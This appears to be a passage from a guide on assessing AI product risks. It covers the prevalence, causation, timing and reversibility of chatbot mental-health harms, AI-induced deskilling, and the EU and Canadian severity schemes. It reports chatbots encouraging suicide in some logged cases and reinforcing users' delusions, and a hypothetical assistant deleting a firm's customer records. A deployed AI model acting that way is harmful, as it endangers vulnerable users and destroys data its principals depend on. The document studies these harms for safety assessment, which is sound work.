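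Single messages are a poor basis for grading severity. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, argues that the risk builds up over days or weeks, and that users can lose sleep and withdraw from other people without the chatbot ever writing anything overtly unsafe. An assessor can see some of this by comparing a user's logs from one month to the next, for example if conversations have moved from the evening to four in the morning or the user has stopped mentioning friends. Someone has to ask the user about the rest. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* gives doctors topics for that conversation, including attachment to the chatbot, contact with reality and the effect on daily functioning.

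Two assessors should grade each serious case independently, because even specialists disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were acceptable.

### From a weekly percentage to a number of people

The same document contains the best-known figures on how often chatbot users are in trouble. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week:

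- 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania,
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent,
- 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. For suicidal planning the arithmetic is:

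800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The same calculation gives 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the user base had passed 900 million by February 2026. If the 0.15% share had stayed the same, that would be 1.35 million people, but the share may well have changed. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved, and researchers were still citing the October 2025 percentages a year later.

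The 1.2 million figure can't be read as the number of people ChatGPT harms each week, partly because of measurement error. When a condition is rare, even a good detector flags many people who do not have it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 in every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and the software flags 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other 99,900 users, that adds about 100 people, so more than half of the flagged users have no such plans. The software also misses some people who are planning suicide but never mention it in their messages.

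Even a perfect detector would not show whether a chatbot caused the distress it detected. In the US government's yearly survey on drug use and health, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will therefore have many such people among them, even if it has no effect on anyone's mood. Distress may also lead people to use chatbots, which would make the share higher among users than in the general population. Diel and colleagues describe a study that followed people over time and found that poor mental health predicted later problematic chatbot use, but not the reverse.

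A risk assessment needs to measure the difference between what happened to the users and what would have happened to the same people without the product. Perhaps 2% of the 1.2 million users (24,000 people) are worse off because of their conversations, or perhaps 5% (60,000) are better off. The weekly estimate would be 0.15% in either case.

### Trials that looked for harm

In a randomised trial, researchers assign who uses what at random, so the groups start out alike and a later difference between them is probably due to the product.

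In the most frequently cited trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to type or use one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open conversations. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also saw slightly less of other people. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can compare ways of using one but can't show whether using one caused either change, which could be due to the season.

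Headlines reported that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so this is a correlation, and lonely people may simply talk to it for longer. The trial does support comparisons between the assigned groups, but the differences were small. Personal conversations left people a little lonelier than open ones (a regression coefficient of 0.03, with loneliness scored from 1 to 4) and a little less dependent on the chatbot.

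Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran a larger trial for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They adjusted a language model internally so that it encouraged a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. The versions that encouraged a relationship more strongly raised participants' sadness at parting by 6 points on a 100-point scale, but had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or well-being.

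Topic had a slightly larger effect. People randomly assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. Compared with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional group looked no worse and the political group looked better. That comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that the emotional group missed out on a benefit more than they were harmed.

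Kirk and colleagues also looked for a pattern in which people want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used an eager version instead of a reserved one, about one more showed this pattern. It is a warning sign worth monitoring but not a diagnosis, and it has no level of its own on the scale above.

In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either chatted with the companion app Replika every day for three weeks or played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that among 183 people, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and that a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

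None of this rules out serious harm to a few people. The average effect would be zero if a chatbot did nothing, but also if it helped some users about as much as it hurt others. Trials are also too small to catch rare events. If no case turns up among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Kuta and colleagues assigned 104 people to a chatbot and recorded no adverse events, which is compatible with harm to 1 user in 35. If the companion chatbot made 1 user in 1,000 depressed, a trial would need about 3,000 users to have a good chance of including even one such case, and the researchers would then have to distinguish it from depression that would have occurred anyway. Trials also tend to exclude the people most at risk, for good ethical reasons. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone under psychiatric treatment.

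### Trials that looked for relief

The evidence that chatbots can relieve distress comes from the same kind of study, and for depression it is better than the evidence that chatbots cause harm. Kuta and colleagues assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention. After three weeks, both chatbot groups had lower PHQ-9 depression scores than the group with no intervention, by a similar and small to moderate amount (0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations).

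There are reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who expect to feel better often report that they do. Many did not finish their sessions, and the comparison of ChatGPT with no intervention was exploratory. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on the ODSIS, which covers lost function and is the measure that matters most for a severity grade.

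Pooled analyses show improvement in depression but differ on anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines ten studies with 1,301 participants and reports an improvement of 0.40 of a standard deviation in depression and almost none in anxiety. An earlier analysis of 18 trials, summarised in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, found improvements of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety.

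These averages cover products built for therapy, many of them older and more tightly scripted than a companion chatbot. Instructions seem to make a difference. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) reports on 60 Afghan women in three groups. One group used GPT-4 with instructions to listen supportively, another used GPT-4 without those instructions, and the third was on a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell significantly in the first group compared with the other two, but with about twenty women in each group, this is only weak evidence. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of an app for students. Users maintained positive moods better than the control group, but negative moods such as depression and anxiety did not change.

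The study with the largest improvement also has the weakest design. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms who used a therapy chatbot, and their depression fell by 0.93 of a standard deviation in ten weeks. Some of the researchers work for the chatbot's developer, Slingshot AI, and there was no control group. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. Even so, 57% of the participants belonged to a group that did not respond to treatment.

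### Users over a year, patients' records and single cases

Studies without random assignment can follow people for longer and include those whom trials exclude. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about a year. People who stayed heavily involved with their chatbots had lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person accounted for most of this link. The researchers controlled for initial well-being, but they measured chatbot use and time with people at the same moment, so they can't tell which came first. The effects were also small, and nearly two thirds of the original sample had dropped out.

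The main evidence on psychosis comes from hospital records. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at a US medical centre and found 28 (0.013%) whose clinicians reported that chatbot use had made a psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. Only three seemed to have been healthy before using the chatbot, and in 18 cases the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms.

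Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's figures, which include 0.01% of messages. The similarity is a coincidence, because the 0.013% is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and the 0.01% is a share of messages in a week.

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients (Fortune, 2026). They found 38 patients whom chatbot use had possibly harmed, 11 of them with worsened delusions, according to PsyPost. Doctors there do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number is probably higher. The number of such notes rose over time, though Aarhus University's *New research* attributes part of the rise to growing awareness among staff. Both studies show that clinicians see such patients, but they cannot establish how common the harm is among chatbot users or whether the patients would have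 stayed well without the chatbot.

Individual case reports show how tangled the causes are:

- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week.
- The man in Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had taken drugs. The chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but the doctors did not consider it the primary cause.
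- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old who was already under treatment for psychosis when he began to spend most evenings with a chatbot. It can't have started his illness, though it may have kept him from getting better.

For a risk file, such cases are most useful as evidence about the steps of a scenario, as are the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. When users wrote of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged it or pointed to help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. This is direct evidence of the hazard, but it comes from 19 people who volunteered because something had gone wrong. Most of those conversations were with GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Depression scores fell in the ChatGPT group of the trial by Kuta and colleagues, which used the same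 model, and that result is compatible with the harmful responses in the logs.

The evidence goes out of date quickly. Transluce, which tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still have trouble when suicide comes up in fiction or roleplay. Because the users were simulated, the study measures the hazard but not how many people come to harm.

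### What the lawsuits have established

Families have brought the gravest cases to court. *Garcia*, over the 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, was among the first. In 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, and that November, as Moore and colleagues note, seven more suits accused the company of causing dependency, delusions and suicides. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

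None of these suits had led to a finding of liability by late October 2026. *Garcia* ended in a settlement, without a finding on whether the chatbot caused the death. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several US states have subpoenaed documents from OpenAI, but this only opens an inquiry.

The deaths in these cases are facts. When a complaint quotes a chat log, the quotation is evidence of what the chatbot wrote, though the plaintiff's lawyers chose the passage. In every case, it remains an allegation that the chatbot caused the death or that a better design would have prevented it.

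An assessor can grade severity before any verdict, because doubt about cause does not affect it. A suicide is level 4 whoever turns out to be responsible. The assessor should account for the doubt when estimating the probability of the step at which the conversations make the user worse, by giving a range and the reasons for it.

Some lawsuits over deaths do not involve mental illness. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for a woman to come off her seizure medicine. Even if true, the claim is not evidence that chatbots cause mental illness.

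### Putting the benefit in the file

Relief for one user does not make another user's depression any milder, so the file should record benefits separately and never use them to lower a severity grade. Suppose the companion chatbot has 100,000 users, makes 100 of them depressed, and somewhat improves the mood of 5,000 who were already low. Listing only the 100 would misstate the product's effect on its users as a group. It would also leave out the benefit they would lose if the company switched it off, which is separate from the grief that some feel when a companion disappears. Subtracting one number from the other would also be misleading, because each of the 100 loses far more than each of the 5,000 gains.

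The company also has to show that its own product produces the benefit. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Kuta and colleagues asked their ChatGPT group to have three conversations a week, each lasting at least ten minutes. No trial has tested what happens when people talk for an hour most evenings to a chatbot that tends to agree with their worst thoughts about themselves, as the companion chatbot's typical user does.

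## Separating immediate harm from delayed and cumulative harm

If a driverless taxi breaks a road worker's leg, the injury is immediate and people at the scene can call the company within minutes. A companion chatbot may make a user depressed over several months without the company ever hearing about it. The two harms may get the same severity grade, but the chatbot can harm other users in the same way while the depression goes unnoticed.

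### Latency, detection time and stopping time

Latency is the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of the harm. Detection time runs from the harm's appearance until somebody recognises it and connects it to the product. Stopping time runs from detection until the product no longer exposes anyone to the hazard.

Latency is different from detection time, though people often confuse them, because a harm can appear at once and still go undetected for months. If a chatbot tells a user the wrong dose of a medicine, the user may be in hospital by morning without anyone there knowing about the chatbot. Legal reporting deadlines don't prevent this delay in detection, because they generally start only when the company learns of the incident.

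An example with invented figures shows how much these periods matter. Suppose a software fault in a large taxi fleet injures 20 people a day. The injuries are immediate, the company recognises the problem within a day, and it needs another day to stop the cars:

20 × (0 + 1 + 1) = 40 people

Now suppose that one chatbot user a day has a conversation that makes them ill 90 days later. After the first illness, the company takes 60 days to make the connection and 10 more to correct the fault:

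1 × (90 + 60 + 10) = 160 people

The chatbot harms a twentieth as many people per day as the taxis but four times as many in total. On the day the company corrects it, only 70 of the 160 people it harms are ill. The other 90 fall ill over the next three months, so the company could wrongly conclude that its correction failed.

The company can't shorten the latency, but it can look for earlier signs. If users' messages become noticeably darker 20 days after the harmful conversation, and the company needs 10 days to notice and 10 to correct the fault, the total falls to 40 people, the same as for the taxis.

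### Single and repeated exposure

The United Nations' system for labelling chemicals makes a useful distinction for harms of this kind by classifying organ damage from a single exposure separately from damage from repeated exposure. Hexane, a solvent, carries both kinds of warning. Breathing a lot of the vapour once can make a worker drowsy, and breathing smaller amounts every day for months can damage the nerves.

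For an AI product, an exposure might be one conversation, one car trip or one task done with the system's help. That gives three patterns of harm:

- Immediate harm appears during a single exposure or within hours of it.
- Delayed harm also comes from a single exposure, but appears days, months or years later.
- Cumulative harm comes from repeated exposure, where no single exposure would have been enough to cause it.

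*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each decision to hand a task to an AI may be reasonable, even efficient, but that many such decisions cumulatively erode the skill involved.

Harm is cumulative when earlier use of a product makes later use more dangerous. The thousandth conversation with the companion chatbot may well be more dangerous than the first, because by then the user has stopped seeing friends and the app has stored months of bleak messages to draw on. Repeated taxi trips past roadworks are different, because each trip carries the same small chance of a crash regardless of how many came before.

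Both invented products can cause all three patterns:

| What happens | Pattern | Latency | How the company might find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi hits a road worker | Immediate | None | Crash sensors or a phone call |
| The worker develops post-traumatic stress disorder | Delayed | Weeks or months | A legal claim |
| Remote staff who rarely need to help the taxis become slow to spot a closed road, and one day fail to prevent a crash | Cumulative | Months or years | Regular tests of the staff, or the crash |
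| A chatbot reply causes a panic attack | Immediate | Minutes | The user's next messages |
| The chatbot persuades a user to stop taking a medicine, and the illness returns | Delayed | Weeks | Perhaps never |
| The chatbot confirms a user's worst thoughts every evening until they become depressed | Cumulative | Months | A relative's complaint, or a change in the logs |

The remote staff's loss of skill is a step in the harm scenario, and the harm itself is the injury in the crash. The injured person may never have used the system that weakened the staff's skills.

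### Doctors who used AI in colonoscopy

The best-known attempt to measure this kind of skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. If doctors come to rely on the marks, they may miss more adenomas when the system is off, and a patient could develop cancer years later.

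Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it on randomly scheduled days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in roughly the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when the doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

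Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards the figure was 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

A random schedule determined which later examinations in this study used AI, but the comparison between the earlier and later periods was not randomised, so the schedule can make the study look stronger than it is. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper arguing that deskilling and addiction are overlooked AI risks, mentions the random assignment and concludes that exposure to AI substantially reduced the doctors' abilities, which is a firmer conclusion than the design can support.

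The clinics also got busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one (with and without AI), mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection, and doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking for growths.

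The detailed results are mixed. Detection fell at all four clinics, as one would expect if AI had a general effect. But the number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed almost the same, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen male doctors' rate fell by only 2.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average anyway.

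The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the same group of doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier, though after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have missed more. Either would lower the rate both with and without AI.

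Follow-up studies have not found the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group's unaided rate had clearly changed. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a modest loss of skill, but probably not with one as large as in Poland.

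The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,712 colonoscopies at one Japanese centre where half the rooms had AI, and reports no decline in unaided detection over three years. The Japanese setting is closer to the Polish one, though the doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could hide a loss.

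*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. There is also some evidence on the harm itself, from a US study reported by HMP Global Learning Network. In that study, 0.11% of patients were diagnosed with bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. Other improvements could explain the difference, and the figures do not show how doctors perform when the AI is off.

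A company should therefore treat the Polish result as a reason to test for loss of skill, not as an established rate of harm. The study also illustrates slow detection. Its last examinations took place in March 2022, and the journal published the results in August 2025. If the effect was real, it appeared within about three months, but most hospitals could not have learned of it for nearly three and a half years.

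### Dependence and loss of skill in other users

Experiments outside medicine provide better evidence of cause but cover much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In one, some participants solved fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others solved them without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, against 74% in the control group, and skipped more of them.

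That gap was probably overstated. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second trial excluded people based on a test taken before the AI became available. The gap shrank, with the AI group scoring 71% and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Participants who said they mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain their scores.

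These effects appeared after 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers measured them straight away. They could come from a brief loss of motivation, especially as participants faced no penalty for wrong answers. The trials do not show whether the effect grows over months of use or disappears by the next day, which an assessor needs to know to judge cumulative harm.

Other studies suggest that the way people use AI affects how much skill they lose. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated assistant for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. Their performance depended more on how much reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that users handed less of their thinking to the AI when they were given feedback on it. Providers might therefore be able to reduce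 the loss of skill without removing the assistant.

The evidence on emotional dependence covers a longer period but is weaker on cause. In their year-long survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues also tracked changes in use. Of the 439 people who answered both surveys, 108 had stopped using the app. Among the other 331, the number who described their chatbots at least partly as companions rose from 173 to 217. People who used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it a year later, and to confide in it more.

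Counting only the people who stayed makes attachment look more persistent than it is among users in general. The figures also do not show whether users who wanted to stop could, which is the important question for dependence.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) discusses another result from the 28-day ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI. Participants initially preferred people to AI for emotional support, but by the end their preference had moved towards AI. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so something else may have caused the change. If the conversations caused it, general-purpose assistants can also create dependence, and rules that cover only companion apps would miss that dependence.

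### How existing schemes treat time

EU product-safety rules can account for slow harms because they use the probability of harm over the product's foreseeable lifetime. Suppose 1 in 2 million conversations with the companion chatbot gives a user a dangerously wrong dose. On the European Commission's scale, that is "extremely rare". But a user who has 300 conversations a year for two years faces a total chance of about 600 in 2 million, or 1 in 3,300, which moves the harm up three bands to "unlikely".

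This multiplication works only when each conversation carries roughly the same independent chance of harm. For depression that builds up gradually, the assessor needs to estimate the probability over the whole period of use. The rules do not specify the lifetime of a hosted app. Three quarters of respondents to Zhang and colleagues' second survey were still using Character.AI after about a year, so an assumed lifetime of a few weeks would be too short.

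When scenarios have different risk levels, EU authorities use the highest. This is sensible for deciding whether to act, but it means that a cumulative harm rated medium does not affect the overall result if an immediate harm is rated high.

OpenAI makes timing an explicit criterion in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which prioritises AI capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm that builds up gradually can therefore qualify only if it is irreversible, however many people it affects.

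These criteria date from the April 2025 version of the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows the company still applying it to a new model two weeks later, so the criterion may change but had not obviously been dropped. The criterion is reasonable for a framework about severe harm from the most capable models, but a company that used it for a companion app would exclude many of the harms that matter most there.

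Schemes that rate single incidents can also miss cumulative harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements, includes among systemic risks a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". Sixty separate suicides by users over a year would not meet that numerical test, although the definition is open-ended and could cover them in another way. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates reported incidents individually, so it can also miss a harm that never produces a distinct incident.

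### Which harm to deal with first

There are good reasons to deal with immediate harm first. Its cause is usually clearer, since a car that hits a worker leaves sensor data and witnesses. It is also more urgent, because another taxi may reach the same roadworks tonight. The victim is known, and the company can help them and owes them an explanation. A suspected cumulative harm may turn out to be small or absent, as the Norwegian colonoscopy results show.

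But new immediate harms keep arriving. Suppose a safety team can investigate four faults a month and receives five reports of immediate harm in the same period. If it always takes those first, it will never investigate whether the chatbot is making long-term users depressed. The evidence will stay weak, and the team will have the same reason to postpone the work next month. The people affected are as real as the road worker, even if nobody can name them yet.

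Immediate harm should come first when the company decides what to stop today, but it should not take up all the time for investigation. A practical solution is to give cumulative harm a separate rating, with its own review date, a named person in charge and reserved staff time.

The review date should depend on how long the harm is expected to take to appear. If depression typically takes six months to develop, a review after three months cannot show that the chatbot is safe. The company could admit half of its first applicants at random and put the others on a six-month waiting list, then compare the two groups' PHQ-9 scores. It would need to direct people in urgent distress to other help. It could also agree in advance to bring the review forward if, for example, the share of users chatting after 2 a.m. rises by half.

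The company also has to decide beforehand what happens if it has no usable data by the review date. Keeping the old rating would reward the company for not collecting data. A safer default is to raise the rating or limit long sessions until the data exist.

In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend protecting skills by measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. The taxi company could do this by giving its remote staff simulated road closures every month and timing their responses. These tests should start when staff join, because the company cannot collect a baseline later. Budzyń and colleagues could measure a fall in performance only because the clinics had records from before the AI arrived.

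## Judging whether a harm can be undone

Reversibility is how far, how fast and with how much effort somebody can undo a harm. A broken thigh bone usually heals. A company can reopen an account that it closed by mistake, but it can't take back an email once somebody has read it. If a company writes only "reversible" in a risk file, readers can't tell whether it means the injury, a decision or something it has released.

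### The injury, the decision and the release

An injury is reversible if the person recovers. A decision is reversible if someone with the authority can overturn it, as when a benefits office grants on appeal a claim that its software refused. A release is reversible if whoever released the material can get it back. The material might be a chatbot's reply, a leaked conversation, a faked photograph or a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that let anyone with a copy run the model.

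All three can come up in one case. Suppose the companion chatbot has a feature that looks for suicidal messages and alerts a contact the user has named. It wrongly flags song lyrics as a farewell note, suspends the account and emails extracts from old conversations to the user's brother. The company restores the account the next morning, which reverses the decision. The brother has already forwarded the extracts to their parents, so nobody can reverse the release. The user is humiliated and becomes depressed, but recovers after five months, so the injury turns out to be reversible, though slowly.

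The file needs all three answers because they affect different parts of the assessment. Severity depends partly on whether the person recovers, and how long the harm lasts depends partly on whether somebody can overturn the decision. If a release can't be reversed, the number of people harmed is hard to limit, though no individual injury gets worse. For example, if a model with published weights has a dangerous fault, the stopping time in the earlier calculation has no limit because other people's copies keep running.

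In a breach of privacy, releasing the material is nearly the same as doing the harm, because the violation lasts as long as other people have it.

### The EU's four levels of recovery

EU product-safety law builds reversibility into severity. In Delegated Regulation 2024/3173, the European Commission tells national authorities to sort harms into four levels according to whether the person can recover and to what extent. The health column, shortened here, largely matches the 2019 guidelines. Beside it, the regulation has a column for other kinds of harm:

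| Level | Harm to health or safety | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually complete recovery after basic treatment | Usually reverses completely within a short time, without a specialist |
| 2 | More or less complete recovery within six months | Reversible within a certain period, but only with a specialist's help |
| 3 | Normally a hospital stay, with effects on functioning for more than six months or permanently | A significant effect that specialists can reverse with significant effort, and that is otherwise irreversible |
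| 4 | Possible death, effects on reproduction or offspring, or severe disability | A large effect that is irreversible in several respects |

The right-hand column covers interests such as property, the environment, public security and economic transactions, where EU legislation on a particular type of product protects them. A company can also use it for losses other than injury or illness. Suppose an AI assistant deletes a small firm's customer records. The loss is level 1 if the owner can restore them from the recycle bin, level 2 if a technician has to recover them from a backup, and level 3 if a data-recovery laboratory has to spend weeks on the damaged disk. It is level 4 if the records can't be recovered, and the firm loses customers and can't meet its legal duties as a result.

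The levels don't measure reversibility alone. If a road worker nearly bleeds to death but recovers completely, the injury is still level 4 because it could have been fatal. That is sensible for a severity scale, but it means readers can't infer the chance of recovery from the level.

The table also has no obvious place for harms that are small but permanent. A faint ringing in the ears may never go away, yet it needs no hospital stay and barely affects what the person can do. Losing a single holiday photograph is also minor but can be permanent. The regulation lets authorities depart from the table in exceptional cases if they justify it, but its examples are cultural and climatic differences. A simpler solution is for a company to grade the severity and note beside it whether the harm is permanent.

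### Canada's levels

Canada's government once described its levels of AI impact mainly by reversibility, though it never scored them that way. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit. It doesn't bind companies. The 2023 version has four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact, and describes the typical effects of each:

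- Level I decisions often lead to effects that are "reversible and brief".
- Level II effects are likely reversible and short-term.
- Level III effects can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing.
- Level IV effects are "irreversible and perpetual".

The software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

A department finds its level by filling in a questionnaire. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and converts the total into a percentage. Up to 25% is Level I, 26 to 50% is Level II, 51 to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. The tool defines these levels by the size of the impact, from "little to no" to "very high". According to the tool, they also vary with reversibility,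 duration, the context in which the system operates and the data it uses.

The earlier version of the tool put reversibility first. In it, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wrote that the levels "are distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". The directive's fourth review led to the change. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the amended directive and the updated tool to 24 June 2025.

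In its consultation slides, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the secretariat explained that it wanted the descriptions of the levels to reflect more accurately what the questionnaire assesses. Its proposed wording, in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still included reversibility at every level. Level IV would still cover "very high, irreversible and perpetual impacts", but the description would also mention the context and the data.

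### What the points add up to

The mismatch is easy to calculate. The current tool gives at most 52 points for its impact section, which covers reversibility, duration and effects on rights, health and income, among other things. Suppose a system gets full marks on every impact question and no points anywhere else:

52 / 169 = 31%

That is Level II, or "moderate impact". In the earlier tool, the impact section was worth 42 of 126 points, or 33%, which was also Level II. A department could give the worst possible answer about every effect of its system and still be two levels below Level IV, the level that the official description tied to irreversible effects.

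Leaving out the impact section altogether gives an even stranger result. The other sections are worth 117 points:

117 / 169 = 69%

A system that scored the maximum for its data, algorithm and so on, but zero for its effects on people, would therefore be at Level III.

Neither system is realistic. Software that can ruin somebody's life usually handles personal data and serves people in a difficult position, and it gets points for both. But a system with the worst possible impact still needs about 77 of the other 117 points to reach Level IV. Its level therefore depends heavily on questions about other matters, even though the level determines how much human control a decision gets.

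Some of those other questions are useful because a department may know whether its system uses personal data before it knows how much harm the system can do. But when all the scores are added together, a low score for data can hide an irreversible effect. A simple remedy, which the tool does not describe, would be to place any system with grave and irreversible effects at Level III or higher, whatever the department's other answers.

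### How one department answered

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a practical example of judging reversibility. The department wanted to use machine learning to sort old unemployment-insurance claims awaiting recalculation. The software would predict whether a claimant's benefit would rise, fall or stay the same, so the department could close the claims where it expected no change.

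Under the earlier tool, the department answered that the effects were reversible, which scored 1 point. Using personal information scored 4 points, and so did connecting to other IT systems. The reversibility question had four possible answers. If they scored from 1 to 4, as seems likely, answering "irreversible" instead would have added 3 points, fewer than the IT connection did.

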